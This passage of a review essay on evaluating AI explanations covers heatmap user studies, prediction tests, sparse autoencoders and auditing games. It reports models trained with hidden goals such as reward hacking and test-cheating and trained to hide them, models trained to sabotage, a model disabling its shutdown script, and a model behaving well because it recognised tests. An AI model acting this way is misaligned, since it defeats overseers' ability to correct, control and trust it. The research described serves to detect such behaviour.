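Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 14 of the 51 participants named the right rule, that the AI looks for local peaks and valleys. Most of the others named something else, such as the overall trend of the curve or the position of the highlighted area. Across all four conditions, 23 people described only the highlighting, not the curve. The heatmap showed people where to look but not what to look for, the limitation that Colin and colleagues suspected in the fox task.

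People who named the rule usually predicted well, but many who predicted well did not name it correctly. With fully correct heatmaps, 14 people named the rule, and 12 of them got at least 16 predictions right. In all, 23 people predicted that well, of whom 9 named a wrong rule and 2 reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to recognise the relevant shapes without being able to describe them, as people often do with faces. Some may also have had the right idea but expressed it badly in the short written answers that Baer and colleagues had to classify.

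In this experiment, accurate predictions are better evidence that the heatmap was correct than that the participant consciously understood the AI. Heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct never produced high accuracy, so a participant who did very well had almost certainly seen a more correct one. That participant might still be unable to explain the AI to a colleague or notice that its rule was bad.

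Participants' own impressions were a poor substitute for either measure. At 55% correctness, where participants were close to guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly hardly at all when they were not, so people given a misleading explanation would have had little sign that anything was wrong.

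### Limits of a simulated classifier

Baer and colleagues used no real model or explanation method in their experiment. This let them know exactly how correct each heatmap was, but it makes their percentages hard to apply elsewhere. The percentages measure overlap with a known region, and nobody has worked out what deletion score corresponds to an overlap of 70%. It is therefore unclear whether existing methods fall in the range where people could still predict the AI or the range where they were guessing.

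A real attribution method might also scatter its errors across the input or consistently favour certain features, and people may cope with that better or worse than with a slightly misplaced highlight. The shifted heatmaps may have been unusually confusing because they showed one side of a peak and an unrelated piece of the curve. Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the less correct ones merely failed to help or drew attention away from the right place.

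The AI's rule was also much simpler than those of most real models. Only one region of each curve mattered, and it was both necessary and sufficient for the answer, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency could not conflict. Fewer than half of the participants did well with one region, and several interacting features would leave people with more to work out, even from a fully correct heatmap.

Finally, the supposed AI was always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. That would not hold for the husky and wolf classifier, where an accurate heatmap marks the snow and a misleading one might mark the animal. Baer and colleagues propose a future study that varies the two kinds of correctness separately, to find out whether people notice a model's bad reasoning when the explanation reveals it. Such a study could also include heatmaps that match the task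 but not the model, the plausible but unfaithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg consider most dangerous.

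## Tests by prediction, auditing and other practical tasks

Baer and colleagues could score people's predictions because they had invented the AI's rule. Nobody knows what rule a large language model follows, but anyone who can run the model can check a prediction by asking it a new question. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by giving it to an observer and measuring how well the observer does a task, such as predicting the model's next answer or finding a flaw that someone deliberately trained into the model. The observer is often another language model, so the results may not apply to people.

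### Predicting answers from a model's own explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 language models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered binary questions about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or whether a car should swerve when someone will die either way. It also explained each answer. An observer then predicted how the same model would answer a second question about a case that differed from the first case in at most two details, such as the patient's age. The researchers took these second cases from the datasets because invented edits can produce medically inconsistent patients.

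Five language models acted as observers. Each saw the first case, the model's answer and the second case, and made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers express the benefit as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations remove a third of the errors, a normalised gain of 33%.

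Explanations helped observers predict all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives normalised gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 6% on the moral dilemmas and 43% on a diabetes dataset. Less than half of the shortfall from 100% arises because models sometimes answer the same question differently, which no explanation could help an observer predict. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect observer could have achieved a gain of 78%, and the actual gain was 36%.

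Between 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

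### Whether a predictive explanation is a true one

An explanation could improve predictions simply because it is a sensible account of the case. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalised gain with the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
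| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The other model's explanation gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though that model had no information about how the first had reached its answer. Most of the benefit is therefore not evidence that a model can report its own computation. Models probably learn to rely on similar factors in heart disease, so one model's explanation of a diagnosis fits another's answers fairly well.

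*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points to self-knowledge that outsiders lack. Some of this advantage may come from the reasoning that many models write out before answering, although the Gemma models write none and still had an advantage. But the same training shapes what a model tends to say about heart disease and how it tends to answer questions about it, so the two could agree without the model examining its own workings.

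Even perfect predictions of a model's answers would not show how it computes them. Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 is false, but anyone who believes it will correctly predict Claude's answer to every sum it gets right. A prediction test can refute a claim about behaviour, such as GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures, but it can't distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same answers.

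### Predictions with tools that read activations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran a similar test on tools that describe a model's activations. They built an automated system that searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For each edit, the system collects 30 responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a Gemma model made a mistake in code for generating a random number, apparently because of misleading parameter names.

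The observer, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some observers could also make five calls to a tool. The tools were a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and two systems that describe activations in ordinary sentences.

No tool improved on reading the exchange alone. This result held for two target models and three families of observer, even after attempts to get the observers to use the tools better. One tool did help in the random-number case, because it described the model as probably generating a whole number between a minimum and a maximum. Elsewhere the tools missed the relevant information or misled the observer. They usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the observer could already see, but almost never identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour.

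Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these behaviours were simple, and that a researcher could have settled each question by running the edited prompt. Anthropic mainly uses these tools where that check is unavailable, for example to judge whether a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. But that judgement is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought otherwise, which is again a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations.

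### Searching for a planted flaw

Auditing a model is harder than judging a proposed edit, because nobody tells the auditor what to look for. Researchers plant the flaw themselves so that they can tell whether an audit has succeeded. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and usually also trains it not to reveal it. Investigators who don't know what was planted then examine the model and report what they think is wrong.

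Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with four teams of people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores its answers, and that three of the four teams discovered it. Four results are too few to show which tools helped the teams succeed, and a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again.

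Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an AI agent that played the same game and won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, but researchers can restart it as often as they like. When a second system combined the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on other games.

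Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to discourage the model from confessing, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

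| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the agent has begun, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
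| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model and do not explain its computation. Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest models to audit, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. These tools made little difference when the behaviour came from example conversations, and slightly lowered the success rate when the training against confession was stronger.

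Some behaviours were exceptions. On one of the easier models, which opposes regulation of AI, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. The SAE showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias became clear. But on the same model, the agent succeeded 14 times with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 times with each of two outside tools.

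A tool can also supply the right information without the agent using it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only handles the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and never looked for the cheating. A failed audit may therefore reflect the investigator's skill more than the accuracy of the explanation. Honesty steering, by contrast, made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

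A successful audit is better evidence. The agent has to find one behaviour among an enormous number of possibilities, so a tool that repeatedly leads it to the right one must be supplying real information about the model. That information can still be vague or partly wrong. In the AI regulation case, the features only had to suggest a topic, and the agent established the bias by talking to the model. The finding also describes what the model does without explaining how. Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training can leave clear traces in a model's activations, and flaws that arise more diffusely might not leave such traces.

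### A toxicity audit with a simulated participant

Guo and colleagues used a simpler audit to measure how much SAE features help an investigator. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they had one of the two models, chosen at random, continue the text. Participants saw the comment and the continuation, sometimes with descriptions of the most important SAE features, and judged whether the continuation came from the toxic model.

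Adding one or two features to the text did not raise average accuracy. Three features raised it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4 (95% confidence interval 3 to 5). An ideal reasoner would have learned nearly everything useful from the first three, so the participant left much of the available information unused.

Explanations could in principle add more in an audit than in ordinary decisions. Guo and colleagues proved that an explanation is worthless to an ideal reasoner, but they assumed that the input and output determine the explanation. In an audit, the model itself is unknown, so that assumption may not hold. The toxic model and the other one might continue a comment in the same words while their activations differ, in which case the activations would contain evidence that the text does not.

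Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, instead of a person to make the judgements, and had also used it to write the feature descriptions. The prompts that included features also gave Qwen the role of a security analyst checking a model for harm. The prompts without features left this out, so some of the gain over the text alone could come from that wording. The wording can't explain the rise from one feature to five, because those prompts were otherwise the same. A placebo condition with irrelevant features would show how much of that rise depended on the content of the descriptions.

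### Language models in place of people

Whether Qwen is a valid substitute depends on who will use the explanations. Anthropic already uses agents to help audit its new models, and for that purpose a test with an agent measures how well the explanations serve their actual user. If people will use the explanations, the agent's score is only a proxy, and by Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard someone should first check it against human performance.

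In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne tested how well a language model could use descriptions of 27 SAE features to pick out the texts that activate each feature. Descriptions written by human experts averaged 67.6%, compared with 83.8% for a standard automated method and 81.6% for an agent. An expert described one feature as responding to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and the model picked out the right texts 59% of the time. It did so 97.5% of the time with the automated description, which mentioned only "so far".

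Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' descriptions were more accurate and that the qualifications confused the language model. They were judging by their own criteria, so the descriptions may instead have been worse. The people in this experiment wrote the explanations but did not use them. A human reader might have coped better with the longer description, or might have preferred the short one too.

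Anthropic found that agents working as auditors lose track of long investigations in a way that a person wouldn't. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an agent examine five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The person and the agent together identified all three, but the agent's own report and scores exposed only one, because clear evidence in single conversations got lost in the summary of thousands of conversations. An explanation that helps an agent with such weaknesses might do little for a person, or vice versa.

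These audits involved people, but neither isolated what an explanation of the model's internals contributed. That would require giving some auditors the explanation and others a placebo, then comparing how often each group finds the flaw. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, cites a different kind of human test, in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. This is evidence of utility for learning chess, but a concept could improve a grandmaster's play without accurately describing how AlphaZero chooses its moves.

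### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would split a model's activations into the concepts the model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts to compare an SAE's features with, so for several years researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they could rebuild the activations from a few features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if SAEs did find the model's concepts, their features should also improve performance on a practical task.

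The researchers trained probes to detect properties of a text from a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets covering properties such as whether a headline ran on the front page or a tweet expresses happiness. SAE features seemed most likely to help when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts. A probe that starts from meaningful concepts should need less data and be less affected by mislabelled or unrepresentative examples.

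To make the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner with a toolkit of five standard classification methods that work on the raw activations. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on a validation set and applies it to new test data. The experiment measures whether adding SAE probes to the toolkit improves the test results. Choosing the method on validation data prevents researchers from training many SAE probes and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test.

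With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes had no meaningful advantage with scarce or unbalanced data either. For mislabelled data and unfamiliar texts, where a validation set is a poor guide, Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard method. The SAE probe did no better on mislabelled data and often did worse on unfamiliar texts, such as sentences in another language.

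The features' descriptions had some value. On two of the datasets with unfamiliar texts, a language model read the descriptions of the eight features in a probe and ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature improved the probe's score by 0.024 and 0.052, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SAEs also helped reveal errors in the datasets, but simpler methods found them as well.

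This is good evidence against using SAEs to build probes, but weaker evidence about whether SAE features describe the model correctly. An SAE could identify the right concepts and still lose details that a probe on the raw activations can use. The raw probe may also use information that the model doesn't. Kantamneni and colleagues say that SAEs may be useful for other tasks, and in the audit of AI regulation an SAE helped the agent discover something it had not known to look for.

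Simple methods have also done better in other tests. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark for controlling what language models write, where changing the prompt or retraining the model often worked better than intervening on its internal representations.

### Proxy tasks and actionability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on current models that stand in for those problems. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuild activations, and concluded that it had learned far more from trying to use them. It also recommended starting with the simplest method that might work.

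In the team's own study of shutdown, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied. They tested the explanation by changing the prompt, without having to examine the model's activations.

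Orgad and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should judge interpretability work by whether it leads to decisions or improvements outside interpretability. They rate work on how concretely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. A paper that says its findings could inform safety research rates low on both. They complain that researchers mostly compare interpretability methods with one another, and recommend also comparing them with prompting and retraining. When an explanation is meant for users, they want researchers to test whether it improves users' performance, which they say typically requires human subjects.

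### Success without explanation

A method can succeed at a practical task without explaining anything. Retraining, for example, often corrects a model's behaviour without showing how the model works. Even when a method relies on an explanation, as ROME does when it edits facts in a model, its success is weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Orgad and colleagues count among the practical successes, raises the same difficulty. The model misbehaved in 0% of certain tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, it misbehaved in about 8%. This suggests that the model had behaved well because it knew it was being tested, although changing the activations might also have caused some of the misbehaviour, just as honesty steering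 made models confess to faults they didn't have. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size helps to distinguish these possibilities, because this should disturb the model without removing its awareness of the test.

Orgad and colleagues respond by keeping faithfulness among the criteria. If someone claims to have found the component that compares two items when a model sorts a list, intervening on it should swap those two items and leave unrelated abilities intact. They also argue that a practical application sets a higher standard for an explanation, because it gives evidence that the finding is more than an artefact of the method. This is reasonable when the application depends on the explanation being right, as in the sorting example, but a rough hint may be enough for an audit.

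Others object to judging basic research by its usefulness. Orgad and colleagues cite the researcher David Bau, who argues for following curiosity because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. They agree that exploratory work is valuable and don't require all of it to have an immediate application. The DeepMind team also wants some researchers to continue with basic science, but thinks the field already does too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most.

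### Gaming the task

When researchers reward success on a task, methods may improve at the task without improving at what it is meant to measure. Parkhamchuk and Payne saw this happen within a single investigation. Their agent tested four theories about a feature, then made 45 attempts to reword the feature's description for a 2% gain in score, without investigating the feature further. Similarly, a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss any model that deceives people without announcing it.

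But training on a practical task can also teach a model something about its own behaviour that applies beyond that task. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer, although the training had included no hints.

The DeepMind team advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which a proxy task could diverge from the real goal, and to replace it when it does. That is hard when the goal concerns future models, because nobody can yet observe what the task is supposed to track. Testing on varied tasks can partly make up for this. Someone who tested auditing tools only on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, would have concluded that reading activations generally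 helps, but results from the other models in the benchmark contradict this. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of models because they don't know which of their training methods best imitates the flaws of future ones.

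## Why the two research fields accept different evidence

Researchers at machine-learning conferences usually test explanations on the model, while researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) more often test them on people. Several teams have measured what share of papers on explainable AI include tests with people. Their figures range from 0.7% to 22%, mainly because they examined different papers and searched them in different ways.

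### Counting the user studies

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, examined 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. By this count, 56% of the papers tested faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by answering the questions themselves, and agreed with 22. That is roughly one check per question, too few to show how accurate the 11% is. An error rate of three in 25 could distort a figure that small, but could not easily account for the whole gap between 11% and 56%.

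*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews the main text of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of 12 AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 22% included user studies. Experts in the relevant field took part in 23% of those, so only about one paper in 20 included an application-grounded evaluation.

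The choice of conferences could explain most of the difference between these two surveys, so they do not show that user studies became half as common. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on computer vision and language processing. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to smaller sets of 2025 papers from two of these conferences, 19% of the CVPR papers and 20% of the ACL papers claimed a user study.

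The lowest figure, 0.7%, comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI in Scopus, a multidisciplinary database. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human experiment", "user feedback" and "end-user evaluation", which left 253 papers. After reading these, they concluded that 128 of the 18,254 had tested an explanation method with people.

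This calculation assumes that no paper outside the 253 tested anything on people. But the search terms did not include "user study" or "participants", so a paper whose abstract reported a user study with 200 participants could be counted as having no human testing. Other surveys confirm that the figure is too low. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found 97 papers with user studies in five years of just nine HCI and AI venues. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 studies from medicine alone. Pičulin and colleagues examined 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues reply reasonably that even if they had missed nine-tenths of the human studies, the true figure would be only 7%. That would not be far below the 11% at machine-learning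 conferences.

None of the three teams measured HCI research in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite another review for the claim that user studies are more common in HCI, and Rong and colleagues selected only papers with a user study, so they can't say how many papers lacked one. The surveys show that machine-learning researchers rarely test explanations on people, but not how much the two fields differ.

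### The 2018 sanity checks

A third of the papers that Nauta and colleagues read offered no evidence except examples that looked convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* how unreliable such evidence can be. They reasoned that a heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning.

In one test, the researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heatmap after each layer. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network could memorise the shuffled labels, but the labels were unrelated to what the images showed, so it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained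 on the true labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their heatmaps changed considerably. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap however many layers the researchers randomised. So did Guided Backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without using a network. They could not have helped anyone debug the classifier, because they would have looked much the same whatever it had learned.

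Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and a simpler one, multiply a gradient by the values of the input pixels. Because this multiplication carries the picture into the heatmap, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the scores had changed. Positive and negative values no longer fell in the same places, and the correlation between the new and original rankings dropped to zero almost immediately. A person looking at the heatmap might still conclude that the network had detected the bird.

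Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor guide to whether an explanation depends on the model. Their experiments strongly support that conclusion, but they are not evidence against measuring what people can do with an explanation. A heatmap that contains no information about the network should not help people predict the network's output, and Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps made without the network did not help. A prediction test with human subjects could therefore have revealed the same fault, though it would have taken longer than randomising the weights.

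The sanity checks are also weaker than their name may suggest. Nauta and colleagues point out that passing is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. For example, a program that used the weights to generate meaningless noise would pass, because new weights would produce new noise. Failing is also harder to interpret than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. The study combined two objects in one picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to identify one and ignore the other. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its heatmaps were clearly different for a random network. It may have failed the original test partly because most photographs show one main object, whose outline is reasonable to highlight in any case.

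Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomises the layers of a new kind of image classifier and treats the resulting change in its heatmaps as evidence that the heatmaps show which parts of an image the model uses. By the argument above, the change shows only that the heatmaps depend on the model in some way.

### The formation of mechanistic interpretability

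Doubts about heatmaps also influenced the start of mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020. Olah has said he used the term to distinguish the study of circuits from heatmaps, which critics such as Adebayo and colleagues had made less credible. The early articles were about image classifiers. Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, where they turned to language models in 2021 and described their aim as reverse engineering, like recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

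Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the insides of language models since at least 2016, with their own workshop from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. They had trained probes, analysed individual neurons and sometimes intervened on activations. They had also already argued about whether a correlation between an activation and a concept shows that the model uses the concept. The circuits approach was new in computer vision, but in NLP it continued existing work. Many of the people who took it up there did not know this.

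The newcomers often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many joined because they believed that language models could threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, internet forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. A few opposed publishing at all, in case the findings helped others build more dangerous systems. When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing established methods and ignoring about five years of earlier work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a similar account and adds that the newcomers defended their detailed explanations of mechanisms as giving deeper insight.

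Both sides in the dispute studied models, and they disagreed about who had done the work first and how well. HCI researchers hardly appear in Saphra and Wiegreffe's history. Their history helps explain why many researchers came to treat an intervention on activations as better evidence than a heatmap or a probe, but not why they ran so few user studies, since nobody in the dispute was asking for them.

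Even the demand for interventions weakened as the term "mechanistic interpretability" spread. In its strict sense, the term means finding the causal mechanisms inside a network that produce its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that many researchers now use it for any inspection of a model's internals, and some for any interpretability research at all. They suggest that funding from charities and students' interest in the subject encouraged this. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 19% of papers at the machine-learning conferences and 27% at ACL, the NLP conference, claimed to be mainly about mechanistic interpretability.

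### Formal measures without prior human studies

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim expected functionally-grounded evaluation to rest mainly on earlier experiments with people, but their exception for immature methods was easy to apply widely. Nearly every explanation method is immature when first published, and 77% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined proposed a new method. If researchers then move on to the next method, nobody runs the human study that was supposed to follow. This is an inference from the 2017 conditions and the survey figures, since no source has traced what happened to individual methods. Such a pattern would produce the literature that the surveys describe.

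The category of functionally-grounded evaluation also expanded beyond its original examples, such as sparsity. By 2022, Nauta and colleagues were including deletion tests in it, alongside measures of an explanation's size. They repeated Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice that formal measures work best after user studies have confirmed that people can interpret the type of model. But that advice is hard to apply to a deletion test, which is not a proxy for human understanding.

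There is a good case for excluding faithfulness tests from the category. The natural way to check such a test is to apply it to a model whose workings the researcher already knows. Nauta and colleagues list two methods of this kind for checking explanations. A researcher can explain a model simple enough to read directly, or construct data that a model can classify accurately only by following a particular rule. The MIB benchmark similarly scores methods against a circuit that researchers trained into a model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) separately assesses whether people can interpret an autoencoder's features, whether the features reflect the model's mechanism, and whether they are useful for changing or predicting its behaviour.

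Faithfulness tests fit the taxonomy's category for evaluations without human subjects, because the taxonomy sorts evaluations by who takes part and nobody takes part in a deletion test. But evaluations in that category don't all need the same kind of support. The evidence a faithfulness score needs depends on how the researcher uses it. A researcher who reports the score as a fact about the model has to show that the test works on models. If the researcher instead uses it to predict that users will benefit, faithfulness becomes a proxy for utility, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition applies in full. Moshkovitz and colleagues object to this second use. They say that researchers often optimise faithfulness scores without checking whether higher scores go with better results on any real task, and they want experiments with people to settle that question for each task.

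### Possible causes of the difference

The most obvious cause is that the fields make different claims. Someone who claims that an explanation helps doctors needs evidence from doctors, while someone who claims that an attention head copies a name needs evidence from the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a strong expectation in HCI that a system must succeed at its intended task. For example, researchers would judge a program that gives homework hints by students' later test scores. They say that machine learning researchers who propose a general method should show that it works across a range of standard datasets.

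Different claims don't fully explain the difference, because many machine-learning researchers don't limit their claims to models. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls organising a workshop on practical uses of explainable AI and receiving surprisingly few papers about them. Authors commonly justified their methods by citing critical applications or users' trust, but Srinivas saw few real demonstrations. In the conference survey, 76% of papers claimed to demonstrate a practical benefit, such as debugging a model. Researchers can demonstrate some of these benefits without human subjects, for example by using an explanation to improve a model's accuracy, so unsupported claims don't account for the whole gap between 76% and 11%. The clearest evidence comes from Suh and colleagues, who found 237 relevant papers whose titles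 or abstracts mentioned human testing or feedback. Of these, 109 had not tested their method on people.

The two fields' audiences may also differ. Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on models that people can't read directly. Asked who the explanations were for, with more than one answer allowed, 62% named machine-learning specialists. Researchers who write for their colleagues may feel they can judge an explanation themselves, though nobody has tested whether this is why they skip user studies. It would be a poor reason, because specialists can also misread explanations. Half of the respondents named experts in other fields and 29% named non-experts, so the audience can't account for most of the missing studies. The sample was small, mostly academic and perhaps unusually enthusiastic about explanations.

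Researchers most often explain the difference by the cost of user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention that these studies are expensive and slow, but call this explanation anecdotal. Nauta and colleagues collected similar arguments from the literature. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could test on people. Critics also say that crowd workers are badly paid and that few user studies can be repeated or compared. Even some HCI researchers warn that testing a design on users too early can lead designers to abandon a good idea.

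Cost can explain only part of the difference, because HCI researchers face the same expense and run the studies anyway. It matters more in a field that accepts less expensive evidence, such as tests on models. These tests can require a lot of computing (the ROAR experiments used 540 altered datasets), but machine-learning researchers usually have computing time, and the tests do not require recruiting participants or getting ethics board approval.

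Publication norms probably determine which substitutes a field accepts, though the evidence is indirect. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in itself, not just as support for a new method, which implies that reviewers often don't. Srinivas hopes that explainable AI will find an equivalent of ImageNet, the image collection that computer-vision researchers agreed to use to measure progress. A fixed collection suits automatic scoring much better than experiments with people, who differ from one study to the next. Researchers' training may matter too, since Rong and colleagues found that even papers with user studies rarely cited research on human cognition. But no survey here compared researchers with different training, so its effect is a guess.

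Researchers seem able to agree that human testing is important and still publish without a user study. A 2017 paper by Tim Miller and colleagues criticised explainable AI for neglecting users and the social sciences. Suh and colleagues found that 11 of their 253 papers cited it, and only six of the 11 tested their method on people, about the same proportion as in the rest. Eleven papers are too few to show that the criticism had no effect.

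The last possible explanation for the difference is concern with safety. Barez and colleagues argue that methods based on a model's behaviour may fail to detect deception, which is one reason to study its internal mechanisms. An explanation that satisfies users or helps them with ordinary tasks gives little protection if the model behaves well on those tasks and badly elsewhere. This motive is well documented for mechanistic interpretability, but it does not explain the older faithfulness tests for heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues justified theirs by the need to debug models, satisfy regulators and find bias. Concern with safety is also compatible with human-subject studies, because if people are to use an explanation to catch a deceptive model, researchers need to test whether they can. The auditing games with hidden flaws tried to do this.

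The evidence fits the view that the two fields adopted different standards because they made different claims, and that cost and publication norms then let machine-learning researchers keep their standard when they made claims about users. Concern about safety came later and mainly strengthened the demand for evidence from inside the model. The standards are documented, but the influence of cost and norms is inferred from what researchers say and publish.

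### Researchers who cross the division

The later work of Been Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez, who wrote the 2017 taxonomy, shows how much the two fields overlap. Kim co-wrote both the sanity checks and the ROAR benchmark, which test explanations without human subjects. Doshi-Velez co-wrote *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study of what users need that criticises researchers for evaluating explanations only by formal criteria such as faithfulness.

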